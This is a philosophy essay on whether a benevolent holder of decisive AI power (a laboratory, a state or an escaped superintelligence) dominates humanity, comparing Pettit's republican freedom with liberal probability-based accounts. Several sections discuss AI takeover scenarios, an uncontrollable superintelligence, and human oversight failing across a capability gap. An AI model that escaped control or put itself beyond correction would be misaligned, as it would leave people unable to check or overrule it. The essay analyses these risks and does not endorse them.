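# The kindly master problem: republican freedom and benevolent control of powerful AI

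## What republicans mean by a kindly master

In present-day political philosophy, republicanism is a view about what it takes to be free, unrelated to the US Republican Party. Republicans hold that a person is unfree when she is subject to somebody else's unchecked will, even if that person never harms her. Their test case is the kindly master, who holds such power over others and uses it well or never uses it. Nearly everyone agrees that a cruel master takes away his slaves' freedom. Republicans think a kindly one does too, while their critics think this is either false or much less important than it sounds. The dispute is centuries old, but it matters again because some people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to give one company, government or machine more power over everybody else than any ruler has yet had.

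### Rome, Price and the revival

The emperor Justinian's sixth-century law textbook, reproduced in English in Fordham University's *Book I. Of Persons*, opens its treatment of persons with the rule that all men are "either free or slaves". The historian Quentin Skinner explained the contrast in an interview with Richard Marshall. In the *Digest*, a compilation of Roman legal opinion, a slave is someone *in potestate*, in the power of a master, whereas a free person can act in her own right. The Roman historians Sallust, Livy and Tacitus went further, holding that anyone who depends on another's goodwill lives as a slave, however high his position. Tacitus accordingly described the whole senatorial class as living in servitude under the emperor Tiberius. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) traces the word "domination" to *dominus*, the Latin for master.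 On his account, the Romans thought a slave had no liberty at all, however much latitude the master gave.

The Roman evidence is less tidy than this. The *Digest* also contains a definition of liberty, which Macmillan's *Slavery in Justinian's Law Code* translates as the natural power to do what one wishes unless force or law prevents it. That sounds closer to the view of the republicans' opponents. In *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome* (2025), the ancient historian Valentina Arena points out that in private law even a grown son under his father's power was in a position close to a slave's, since whatever he earned belonged to his father. Yet the son was a free man, and in public life he could outrank his father. Arena retells the story of a consul whose attendant made the consul's own father get down from his horse, and the father praised his son for it. She concludes that slaves were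 distinguished by being somebody's property, and that Roman liberty was a matter of public life. Later writers stretched the idea to cover every kind of dependence.

Richard Price, a dissenting minister who defended the American colonists, gave the stretched version its best-known sentence. In *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777) he wrote that people who have masters "cannot be denominated free however equitably and kindly they may be treated". He allowed that a nation can enjoy a good deal of liberty under a mild despot, but only as an indulgence that the despot can withdraw. Price then made a concession that his modern admirers seldom discuss. If there were men on whose wisdom and goodness we could absolutely depend, "they could not possess too much power", and love of liberty itself would send us running to them. He thought there were no such men, since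 nothing intoxicates the human mind so much as power. The two passages seem to conflict, because the first says that kind treatment cannot make people with masters free, while the second implies that a master's goodness could, if it were reliable enough.

By Price's day a rival idea of liberty was gaining ground. Skinner traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1640 still accepted that dependence on another's will takes away liberty, but by 1642 held that a person is free so long as nothing obstructs her movements. Jeremy Bentham and William Paley made a version of this view the orthodoxy of English political thought at the end of the eighteenth century. According to Arena's summary, Skinner argues in *Liberty as Independence* (2025) that hostility to the democratic claims of the American and French revolutionaries drove the change, not the rise of commerce.

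Skinner began to revive the older view in the 1980s, and Pettit developed it into a working political theory. Pettit (2024) recalls in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that he and the criminologist John Braithwaite called it "dominion" in 1990, that he tried "anti-power" in 1996, and that he settled on "freedom as non-domination" in his 1997 book *Republicanism*.

### Being left alone

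Pettit and Skinner attack the orthodox view of freedom, usually called negative liberty, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". On this view, a person is free to the extent that other people do not interfere with her choices. Republicans test this view with the example of a slave owner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a well-meaning master who has a legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases. He could start whipping them tomorrow for fun, but he mostly leaves them alone. Anyone who equates freedom with non-interference has to grant that these slaves have a good measure of freedom, and more than the slaves of a brutal master. Republicans agree that the kindly master's slaves are better off, but deny that they are more free.

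Suppose one of the slaves is a good judge of character. Over the years he learns when to keep out of his master's way, which jokes go down well, and what not to ask for, and the master interferes with him less and less. If freedom is the absence of interference, this slave has become freer by his own efforts, though the laws that bind him haven't changed. Many readers find this harder to accept than the original case, and I think they are right to, because he has learned to bend his life around someone else's will. Kyle Swan (2003), in *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*, quotes Pettit on masters who hardly ever need to use their power, because the people beneath them can be relied upon to keep them happy. Skinner made a similar point to Marshall about self-censorship, that a person who depends on another's goodwill watches what she says even if nobody has threatened her.

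Berlin came close to the republican view when he rejected the idea that only obstacles to what I actually want make me unfree. If that were so, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought this absurd and concluded that freedom requires all of a person's doors to be open, not just the one she happens to push. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit accepts this image and adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the open doors whenever he likes. Anyone who walks through does so because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls this kind of power "standby" control.

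Defenders of negative liberty reply that a doorkeeper should worry us only in proportion to how likely he is to shut the door. Republicans think there is still something to object to even when that likelihood is tiny. They think the same about whole peoples, such as the people of a colony that its empire barely governs.

### Domination, part by part

On Pettit's 1997 definition, as Swan reports it, one party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily with certain choices open to the other. Swan takes this capacity to be a position of power over someone, from which the holder could exploit a weakness. He doesn't count mere physical ability, because almost anybody could hit the person standing next to them, and nobody supposes that we must tie everyone's arms behind their backs to be free.

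In his shorter 2026 restatement, Pettit says that a person suffers domination in a choice insofar as another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. His example is an employer who could fire workers for speaking out about the government but lets everyone say what they like at election time. In Pettit's terms, the workers then have latitude but not liberty, because they speak by permission. Workers can be under the employer's power without knowing it, and may find out only years later. The employer does have to know about it, because someone unaware of having the means to interfere is not, strictly, able to interfere.

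Pettit defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A government that pulps a newspaper removes the option of reading it. If it fines the readers instead, it replaces that option with reading the paper and paying a fine. A lie about what the paper contains leaves the option in place but misrepresents it. Pettit does not count the offer of a reward that I can refuse as interference, because I keep every option I had and gain another. A gift that I could not refuse would reduce my freedom just as a penalty would, however much I liked it.

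Republicans concentrate on the *basic liberties*, the choices important enough in a given society that everyone should be equally secure in making them. Pettit lists managing one's own affairs, speaking and associating with others, moving house, getting hold of material resources and making contracts. The list changes with technology and culture, and everyone must be able to enjoy the liberties on it at the same time. Law, including the decisions judges make over time, therefore has to settle where one person's liberty stops and another's begins. Domination in a trivial choice may be a small evil, but Pettit describes domination in the basic liberties as the domination of a person.

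Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test concerns reasons, not feelings. A timid citizen may fear a neighbour who could do nothing to her, and a brave slave may stare down his master, but neither fact changes who is free. Freedom in this sense comes in degrees, and the test does not require perfect protection. Social norms, or a rich man's dislike of being shunned, may be enough to keep him from using his power over others, in which case the law need not do it.

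The word in the definition that causes the most trouble is "arbitrary", by which republicans mean unchecked. An arbitrary power can still be predictable, but a slave who has learned to predict his master's moods is no freer for it. Pettit distinguishes this arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" is a criticism of the act. If "arbitrary" meant "unjust", a master who treated everyone justly would by definition dominate nobody, and the kindly master would not be a problem.

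Interference can also occur without arbitrary power. Swan's example is Ulysses, whose sailors tied him to the mast and refused to untie him when he begged, but did so on his own earlier orders. Republicans make a similar point about a state controlled by its people, although they disagree about whether that control must come from publicly known rules or from the people themselves.

The association of "arbitrary" with unrestrained whim took hold in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Arena finds that Roman authors mostly used *arbitrium* for a judgement or decision, and that a Roman arbiter was supposed to decide as a good man would, in good faith. On her reading, the Romans relied on personal virtue as the restraint on whoever held power, which modern republicans refuse to do.

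### A generous laboratory

Suppose a laboratory holds decisive AI power, meaning a lead in AI so large that nobody else could stop it from doing what it chose. It pays everyone on Earth a generous income, and it has never interfered with anyone, whether by bans, threats or lies. Anyone may refuse the money, so the payments don't count as interference on Pettit's account of offers. The laboratory has therefore not reduced anyone's negative liberty as Berlin describes it. But its record doesn't matter for non-domination, because it could stop paying or start interfering whenever it wanted to.

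The holder of such power, the controller, might be the few people who run the laboratory, a state that owns the laboratory or has taken it over, or the AI system itself, if it has escaped everyone's control or its makers have handed control to it. Pettit's theory covers all three, because he holds that any agent can dominate, including a collective one. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. His examples are a local council and a team of lifeguards, but the test is not limited to human beings. His condition about knowledge would also apply to an AI, so one that could overpower everybody but did not know it would not yet dominate anyone.

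Nobody holds decisive AI power in October 2026. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (version online in September 2026), gives the main reasons to expect that someone could. 80,000 Hours expects automation to move income from workers to the owners of capital, and to let small groups do work that once needed a huge staff (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak). Companies already use some models that they do not release. Most importantly, the first project to automate AI research might start a loop in which AI systems improve their successors faster than rivals can follow. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the loop may never start, or may slow down and let rivals catch up, and that competition could keep strong models in many hands. It also notes that no country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, that no company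 earns as much as 1 per cent, and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. These figures describe income and government, so a lead in AI could open up before it showed in any of them.

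## The republican case that a generous controller dominates everyone

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the machines' sufferance. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many of those who took such warnings seriously worked on the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a machine far cleverer than people would go on caring about them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that solving this problem would still leave humanity enslaved.

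### The pets of a friendly machine

Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He then applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, and first has to address an objection drawn from the same book. Pettit wrote that power is not arbitrary when its holder must track the interests of the people it affects. A friendly AI would interfere with people only when this served their interests, so it might seem to dominate nobody.

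Sparrow replies that something must force whoever holds power to track people's interests, and that these must be the interests people recognise by their own judgement. That requires people to be able to contest and resist decisions. A dictator who only ever interferes for his subjects' good still dominates them, since they could do nothing if he changed his mind.

A more considerate machine might ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates and carry out their decision, acting as an executive with humanity as the legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, because AI can clearly serve as a tool for people's own ends. But he holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must listen to reasons and justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop them. The machine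 might listen and justify itself better than any human government has, but nothing would force it to stop if citizens were not convinced.

Sparrow says the ultimate check on governments is their citizens' ability to overthrow them. Most writers on superintelligence assume it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, it would consult people only for as long as it chose to. Sparrow allows that our freedom might survive if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to turn on us, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

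Sparrow also argues that people who knew they lived at an AI's sufferance would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please their owners in order to be fed. They would find it harder to make plans, because they would always have to wonder how the AI might respond. He remarks that many women and many employees already know what this is like.

His argument is less careful here than elsewhere. He says that we cannot relate to a superintelligence as equals because we will not be its equals, but Pettit's eyeball test is about power rather than intelligence. A patient can look a much cleverer surgeon in the eye because the surgeon may not operate without her consent. Pandering is not always a sign of domination either. Pettit notes that someone may have good reason to defer to another simply because she wants his affection or patronage, whether or not he has any power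 to interfere with her. People would want a friendly superintelligence's favor and also be subject to its power to interfere, but only that power would make it their master.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who values human freedom has a strong reason to stop work that could produce a superintelligence. Its promoters promise enormous benefits in return for accepting a risk of extinction, but he thinks they seldom admit that people would also lose their freedom.

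### The laboratory, clause by clause

In Sparrow's argument, the master is the machine itself. He turns to human power only when he asks why researchers thought so much more about friendliness than about mastery. He answers partly that our culture thinks of freedom as being left alone, and partly that much of the funding for Friendly AI research came from people and organisations that had grown rich on technology and already held great power over its users. Anyone who conceded that a benevolent dictatorship is still a dictatorship would have to ask whether that power was compatible with liberty. Sparrow stops there, but we can go further by applying each clause of Pettit's definition to the generous laboratory.

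A laboratory with a decisive lead would have the capacity to interfere in Pettit's sense. It could close a newspaper's systems, empty a bank account, or surround someone with convincing lies about her options. But a laboratory dominates people only if it already has this capacity. Pettit distinguishes the power an agent has now from the possibility that some agent might gain it. That possibility should worry people in proportion to how likely it is, but it isn't domination. So a laboratory that is only ahead of its rivals does not yet dominate the world, and republicans who object to the race for a decisive lead are objecting to the risk of domination.

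The next clause concerns discretion. A laboratory has directors, investors, staff who might refuse an order, and a government that makes laws for it. If any of these could overrule the managers, the managers do not hold decisive power alone. A board that can dismiss a chief executive protects everyone from the chief executive, but leaves people outside the company at the mercy of the board. The board may answer all their letters courteously and with good arguments, which gives them the "reason" half of Sparrow's phrase without the "hostage" half.

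Not every power over AI extends to the basic liberties. In 2024 Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) presents this as a company deciding something that belongs to voters. But OpenAI did nothing to prevent Miller from standing himself, so its decision affected a basic liberty only marginally and left it in place. A controller with decisive power could also have kept Miller off the ballot and stopped him from complaining about it.

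Pettit's condition that a dominator must know it has power over others would excuse a laboratory that never tested its systems properly. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objected that an unnoticed power would probably be discovered. Pettit agreed, but he takes this to mean that domination is likely to follow and denies that it has already begun. A laboratory whose business depends on measuring what its models can do would soon discover its power.

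The last condition is that the laboratory be a single agent, even though its shareholders, managers and engineers may want different things. Pettit distinguishes collective bodies that make plans from teams that can only carry out the plans they are given. A company is a body that makes plans, because it forms judgements about new situations and decides what to do. It could therefore turn its power on people it had never considered. Teams can also dominate, within a narrower range. Pettit's lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, and a department might dominate people if it had unlimited power to close their accounts.

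### A generous state

A state meets the first clause, since it taxes, polices and imprisons people. Republicans therefore ask on whose terms it interferes. Pettit names three powers through which a state can dominate its citizens. It may be able to keep them inside its borders against their will. It may be able to single people out, treating like cases differently. And even if it lets people leave and treats them all the same, it may still be able to impose whatever laws it likes on everyone.

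A state could hold decisive AI power without abusing it. Its borders could be open, its courts fair, its elections on time and its wealth shared by everybody. But if the officials who ran its AI could do as they liked and nobody, including the voters, could stop them, the elections would take place only by their permission. The citizens would have what Pettit calls latitude, but not liberty. If the citizens did keep real control of a state with a decisive lead over all others, the state would dominate foreigners but not its own people. Whether that state is a kindly master depends on whether the term requires that its own citizens, as well as foreigners, be unable to stop it.

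Human masters also differ from Sparrow's machine in how their domination can be remedied. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a superintelligent system that honestly tries to carry out a constitutional mandate limited to some task, such as monitoring treaties. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it and must reauthorise it at intervals. Rost argues that it would still have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere, since a legal right to override it means little if people lack the practical ability. Republicans usually deal with a dominating institution by reforming it, with tighter oversight, a narrower mandate or new officials. Rost says this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in capability itself. Central bankers know far more about money than most legislators, but legislators can follow a central bank's performance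 well enough to change its mandate, and occasionally do.

Part of this result comes from Rost's definitions. Rost calls a gap in capability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the ordinary checks to work, so those checks fail across any radical gap. How wide the gap would be in practice remains open. By contrast, reforms could be directed at the laboratory or the state, because the people in charge are ordinary human beings whose reasoning others can follow. But once their lead is decisive, nobody is left who could make them accept the reforms.

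### The laboratory that only gives

A defender of the laboratory might say that it only sends people money, and that the worst it would ever do is stop, which is not interference. A grandmother who stops giving her grandson twenty pounds a month may disappoint him, but she has not interfered in his life.

Republicans can easily answer the objection as long as the laboratory has a decisive lead. The laboratory has only given gifts so far, but it could also seize people's savings or prevent anyone else from offering them a living. A fair test of the objection requires a company without that lead, one so rich that it supports everyone on Earth but whose only power over them is to stop paying.

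Whether stopping the payments counts as interference then depends on the baseline with which we compare the person's position afterwards. She is no worse off than if the company had never paid her, which would make this only the end of a gift, but she is much worse off than she was last month. Hamilton quotes Pettit's earlier description of interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen a person's "situation of choice", which fits either baseline. Kolodny thinks that interference, where it doesn't invade somebody's body or property, comes down to leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to, and Pettit says that his own view is not very different. With entitlement as the baseline, a company interferes when it stops payments that it owes under a contract or statute, but not when it stops payments that it makes as a favour.

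Jonne Maas's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), defines interference much more broadly. In the thesis, I interfere with you if I have the means you need to reach your goal and choose not to provide them. By this definition, the company plainly interferes when it withdraws the allowance, but it also interfered every day before it began to pay. A rich person who ignores a stranger's need would be interfering too. That may be bad behavior, but if it is interference, then nearly everyone with money to spare is interfering with nearly everyone without it, and the word no longer identifies what a master in particular does.

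The company's power to stop paying matters most when it can use that power as a penalty. Pettit's employer, who could sack workers for speaking out, would in one sense merely stop paying them. Pettit still counts a sacking as interference, because it replaces the option of speaking with the option of speaking and losing one's job. The company could do the same by dropping its critics from the list. It would not need to announce the policy, since people would soon work it out. A company that could only stop paying everybody at once, for reasons unconnected with anyone's conduct, would have much less power over what people said.

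The defender can still reply that paying people to keep quiet is only an offer. Someone with a wage or a farm can turn it down, but someone whose skills AI has made worthless and who has no other income hardly can. Refusing would mean losing access to material resources, which Pettit lists among the basic liberties. He recognises that a new technology can make hard-earned skills redundant without anyone intending it. He doesn't think this is domination by itself, but he wants the state to provide for the people affected, partly so that nobody can use their need to get them to accept contracts that put them under someone else's power. A company that feeds people who have no other way to eat could use their need in this way, whether or not it took their jobs.

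The objection is still partly right. Suppose a woman earns a decent living and flatters the company in the hope of a bigger allowance. On Pettit's account, she is seeking patronage that she is free to give up, so a republican who says the company dominates her is stretching the word too far.

### Richer under the same master

Domination comes in degrees. Pettit speaks of a power to interfere at will "or more or less at will", and the more difficult or risky it is for the holder to interfere, the less he dominates. An employer who must defend a dismissal before a tribunal dominates his workers less than one who answers to nobody. The degree also depends on whether the power extends to someone's basic liberties or only to trivial choices. The holder's good nature does not reduce domination, because it affects how he uses his power but does not limit it.

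So making everybody rich does not by itself reduce the laboratory's domination, though it would reduce some domination by others. With money of her own, a worker can walk out on a bullying boss and a wife can leave a husband who controls her, and Pettit has defended a universal basic income on republican grounds. But a laboratory that doubles the allowance can still stop paying it tomorrow, and people who have meanwhile given up their jobs have more to lose. The money would protect them against the laboratory only if they held it securely, and no savings are secure against somebody with decisive power. Universal wealth might thus free people from many small masters and leave them all under a single large one. Pettit's definition gives no way to weigh domination by many small masters against domination by one large one, so a republican cannot simply assume that people would be less free overall.

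### The systems people already use

Matthew Hamilton and Maas apply the same theory to systems that exist now. Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate individuals and whole political communities. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts don't spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. This is not a good example, because Hamilton himself says that if I take your favourite seat on the Metro without knowing it, I interfere with your plans but do you no injustice. An advert that gives away a proposal looks much the same.

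Hamilton is more convincing about cases where somebody makes a decision. Researchers working with Facebook altered what appeared in users' News Feeds, and the users' own posts became more positive or more negative to match. Before an election, Turkey's leaders demanded that X censor some posts. Elon Musk, who owns X, complied, and Turkish voters could not hold him to account. Hamilton grants that recent research has calmed some of the fears about algorithms radicalising users, but argues that the power to influence people is enough for domination. He also denies that users can escape by closing their accounts. Google collects data through the email and document storage that many people need for work, and people who leave social media still live under the politicians its users elect.

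Maas focuses mainly on systems that people cannot opt out of, in health care, the courts and public benefits. In her view, the companies and agencies that build and deploy these systems have uncontrolled power over the people subject to them, who can seldom find out how a decision was made, let alone change it. Her main example is a Dutch system that helped officials allocate childcare benefits and was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks.

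Developers sometimes respond to such criticism by inviting members of the public to help with the design. Maas finds this inadequate because the developers still choose whom to invite and which suggestions to adopt. She compares them to a dictator who happens to treat his subjects well. Like Sparrow's considerate machine, the developers consult people on terms they set themselves.

Maas also claims that everyone in a digital society is dominated, including people whom no such system has yet affected. The dominators are "potential successful innovators", who can release new products before any law exists to restrain them. Pettit disagrees, holding that the possibility of someone acquiring power over me is a concern but does not yet amount to domination. Maas draws on Dorothea Gädeke, who holds that domination depends on social structures and persists even when no particular person is interfering.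 Readers who prefer Pettit's definition can still accept what Maas says about systems that people cannot avoid.

Hamilton says he does not seek to prevent the development of AI, and Maas does not want AI research to stop either. Hamilton asks for recommendations that come with explanations, settings that users can override, and bodies above the nation state to which people can take disputes. Maas proposes a law requiring developers to include the people affected, with an independent party to check that they do.

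### Whether research should stop

Sparrow starts from the same theory but reaches a far more drastic conclusion by adding two assumptions. One is that nobody could control a superintelligent machine. He takes this from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and calls it "an article of faith" in their literature. If people could reliably stop such a machine, it would be like Hamilton's algorithms in this respect, and they would need good institutions to govern it, not a ban. Sparrow admits that he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming, so his conclusion is conditional. His wording is less careful when he moves from halting research that might lead to superintelligence to questioning the wisdom of "researching AI at all", since very little of his argument applies to AI research in general.

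The other assumption is that people would suffer less domination without the machine. If research stopped tomorrow, they would still live under the same employers, officials and governments, many of whom can interfere with them more or less at will. Hamilton discusses a paper by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination. They say an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and makes decisions that are not affected by hunger or pride. Their conditions include that the people's representatives put the system in place and that citizens can contest its decisions. An uncontrollable superintelligence would fail these conditions, and a system that pursues its own goals would probably count as an agent on Pettit's test, so their argument does not defend Sparrow's master. It does suggest that giving up AI research altogether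 would reduce people's freedom in some ways as well as protect it.

A ban would also need enforcers. Sparrow wants the world to treat the development of AI as it treats chemical and biological weapons, with universal condemnation and a prohibition in international law. Inspectors who could shut down any laboratory in any country would hold considerable power themselves. They would probably be much easier to check than a superintelligence, which supports Sparrow's position, though he does not make the comparison. He also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, so long as they recognise the prospect as "threat rather than promise". He thereby accepts that other things can sometimes outweigh freedom, so a strong reason to stop research may not be a sufficient one.

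His conclusion is even harder to apply to human controllers. A company or government acting as master dominates people through its lead over everyone else. A republican could oppose any such lead without objecting to research under rules that kept any one laboratory from gaining one.

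## The case that only the probability of interference matters

Defenders of negative liberty can fear a decisive lead in AI as much as republicans do, but they fear what its holder will probably do with it. In their view, a master reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that he is likely to interfere with her. A cruel master takes away a great deal of her freedom, a kind one takes away little, and one who was certain never to interfere would take away none.

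William Paley raised this point in 1785, eight years after Price wrote that people with kindly masters are not free. Paley thought that writers such as Price had mistaken the safeguards of liberty for liberty itself. We want protection from masters because masters tend to interfere, much as we want locks because burglars tend to steal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paley may have been the first to make the objection, and lists Robert Goodin, Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and Lars Moen among its recent proponents. In *Freedom from Fear* (2007), Goodin and Frank Jackson argue that people are unfree in proportion to the probability of interference. Any driver could swerve into a cyclist, but the sensible question for her is how likely that is.

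### Counting combinations

Carter and Kramer have worked out a version of this view that accounts for the slave who charms his master into leaving him alone, a case that the brief statement above seems unable to explain.

*Freedom and the Rule of Law* (Kramer, 2010) distinguishes a person's particular freedoms from her overall liberty, which comes in degrees. She is free to do a particular thing if it is possible for her to do it, so she either is or isn't free to leave the house this afternoon. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) explains that liberals of this school measure overall liberty by considering the sets of actions a person could perform together and weighting each set by the probability that it will be open to her.

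A highwayman who says "your money or your life" shows why "together" matters. His victim is still free to keep either one, but no longer free to keep both.

Imagine a slave whose master opens the gate only to slaves who have flattered him. She can flatter him or not, and she can go out or stay in, which makes four combinations. The master has closed one of them, going out without flattering him. If she flatters him every morning and goes out every afternoon, she may never find the gate locked, but she has less liberty than someone who could have gone out without flattering him. Suppose too that any master has a 1 per cent chance of keeping her in on a whim. The table gives the chance that each combination is open to her.

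| Combination | Master who demands flattery | Master who wants none | Master who has freed her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter him and go out | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Flatter him and stay in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go out without flattering him | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Stay in without flattering him | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2.99 | 3.98 | 4 |

The numbers are invented, and adding them up treats every combination as equally important. Kramer would give more weight to options that matter more, while Carter keeps such judgements out of the measure. The loss of one combination in four compounds with each further privilege. If a slave has ten such privileges and must flatter her master separately for each, she keeps fewer than 6 per cent of the combinations she would otherwise have.

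Carter and Shnayderman (2019), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, stress that liberals have always counted the interference that would follow if a person chose differently as a limit on her freedom. They borrow the philosopher Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines. At each junction, one choice may lead to a main line with many further branches and another to a siding. A slave who refused to flatter her master would end up in the siding, and that makes her less free even if she never refuses.

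Later events also don't change the probability of interference at a given moment. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette still faced a one-in-six chance of death when he pulled the trigger. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* (Shnayderman, 2012) makes the equivalent point about masters. So a liberal can say that a slave whose master never touched her was less free all along, provided there was a real chance that he would.

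Carter thinks domination nearly always makes constraint more likely. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes him as saying that dominated people are more likely to suffer constraints than they would otherwise be, other things being equal, "as a matter of empirical fact". That last phrase allows for a master to whom the generalisation doesn't apply. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether republicans and liberals are describing one thing in two ways or two things that usually occur together, and admits that his earlier criticism of republicans left this unclear. If the two only usually occur together, a sufficiently kind master could dominate people without making them more likely to be constrained.

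### What flattery can buy

Pettit's main reply builds on Berlin's point that a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit argues that people cannot free themselves by ingratiation either, that is, by winning the favor of someone who keeps the power to refuse them. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a prisoner could become free by flattering his jailer into letting him out, even if the jailer could still lock him up again. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as calling the contented prisoner free, and concludes that freedom requires more than the absence of interference.

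The argument succeeds against anyone who measures freedom by how much interference a person will suffer. It has less force against Carter and Kramer, who measure freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. However well a slave flatters her master, she still cannot both refuse to flatter him and do as she likes, so they agree with Pettit that she has not freed herself.

Flattery with a lasting effect is a harder case for Carter and Kramer. Suppose that after ten years of compliments the master has become so fond of the slave that he leaves the gate open whatever she says. She can now leave or stay, whether or not she flatters him, so by their measure flattery has made her freer. Carter and Kramer could reply that a prisoner who persuades the governor to release him also gains freedom through persuasion, and nobody finds that odd. But a governor who releases a prisoner gives up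 his power over him, while the fond master can lock the gate again tomorrow. Whether the slave is freer therefore depends on whether the master's power matters apart from the chance that he will use it. The ingratiation argument cannot settle that question for someone who doubts that the power matters in this way.

### A master who wants nothing

Republicans and liberals really disagree only about masters like the one in the table's middle column, who wants no flattery and hardly ever interferes. In Kramer's example, which Boccacci retells, a giant is cleverer and stronger than everyone else in her village and could subject them all to her will. She hates the idea of interfering with anyone, so she moves to distant hills where she will never meet them. Kramer thinks it would be strange to say that she makes the villagers unfree, and concludes that power reduces freedom only when it is exercised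 or probably will be.

Boudewijn de Bruin gives a more everyday version of the case. Sue can reach her flat only by lift, and in a country without functioning laws Tania stands in front of the button. Tania is strong enough to keep Sue out, but always steps aside when Sue approaches. De Bruin compares this with a world without Tania, where Sue has more republican freedom but exactly the same liberal freedom, since she can press the same buttons in both.

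Liberals can explain why many of us feel that Sue is worse off with Tania there. Real people who could block our way with impunity sometimes do, and we may be unable to set that knowledge aside in a thought experiment. Republicans answer that the complaint holds even if we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts their aim with that of the old "mirror for princes" books, which taught rulers to be good. Republicans want to make a master less of a master, by limiting his power or his subjects' dependence on him. This explains what they want, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a perfectly reliable prince would leave nothing to fix. The giant may also seem harmless because the villagers never have to deal with her, which suggests the trouble with masters lies in the relationship, as Kolodny argues.

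Boccacci says that defenders of the liberal view must accept that domination can sometimes increase a person's freedom, and gives two cases that Michael David Harbour discussed. If Mussolini really made the trains run on time, some Italians may have been freer to move about under him than after his fall. An unskilled slave with an indulgent master and plenty of resources might have more options than she would if she were free and destitute. The generous laboratory is a larger version of the same case. Suppose its payments double the combinations open to a woman, and there is some chance that it will later take everything away. Weighted by probability, her liberty is greater than before so long as that chance is below one half. A liberal could still advise her to refuse the bargain because it is risky, but not because it lowers her overall liberty.

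### Power held and power that might arise

Liberal critics also say that the republican objection cannot apply only to masters. If people are unfree whenever somebody could interfere with them, then nobody is ever free, because a large enough group of neighbours could always band together against any one person. Thomas Simpson raised this objection, known as the coalition problem, in 2017. Kolodny has since repeated it, calling republicans "possibilists" because they seem to object to mere possibilities.

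Pettit replies with his distinction between a power that an agent already has and the possibility that some agent might come to have it, either because a new agent forms or because an existing one gains the means. The neighbours are not an agent, and each might be willing to attack me without knowing that the others would join in. Pettit contrasts them with the customers in a café full of racists, who do dominate a newcomer if each knows that the rest would back him if he told her to get out.

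Pettit agrees with the liberals that people should worry about interference in proportion to its probability, whoever the source. But he thinks that when somebody already has the power to interfere, people have a second complaint, which does not shrink as the probability falls. Critics who treat republicans as worried about every possible world overlook that this power exists in the actual one. For example, a man with a loaded gun has the power to shoot even if he never fires.

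Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-ten chance of gaining decisive power in the next decade, and an even chance of abusing that power if it does. On Pettit's account, the laboratory does not yet dominate anyone, so its race for power endangers people's freedom but has not yet reduced it. Carter and Kramer include a person's future options in her present liberty, weighted by the chance that those options will be open. On their view, the laboratory has already reduced people's freedom slightly, by adding a one-in-twenty chance that it will interfere with them. They therefore count a present loss of freedom where Pettit does not, even though they are less concerned than he is about a kindly master.

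People may also start seeking such a laboratory's favor early, hoping to benefit later. Republicans need not call that servitude, since the laboratory cannot yet do much to those who ignore it.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent has a power or is only about to get it. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit says that an agent dominates when it can interfere with little or no difficulty or danger. A laboratory that needs several more years of uncertain research does not fit this description. If it only had to start a training run it had already prepared, it would be more like a man whose gun is in the next room. Pettit allows domination to vary by degree in several ways, but he gives no rule for how many steps away a power can be before it no longer counts.

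Pettit says that an agent's ability to interfere may also depend on how psychologically comfortable it is with intruding. This seems to mean that a giant who loathes interfering is somewhat less able to do it. That is closer to Kramer's view than the rest of Pettit's theory would suggest, and it raises the question of whether a will fixed firmly enough would remove the power altogether.

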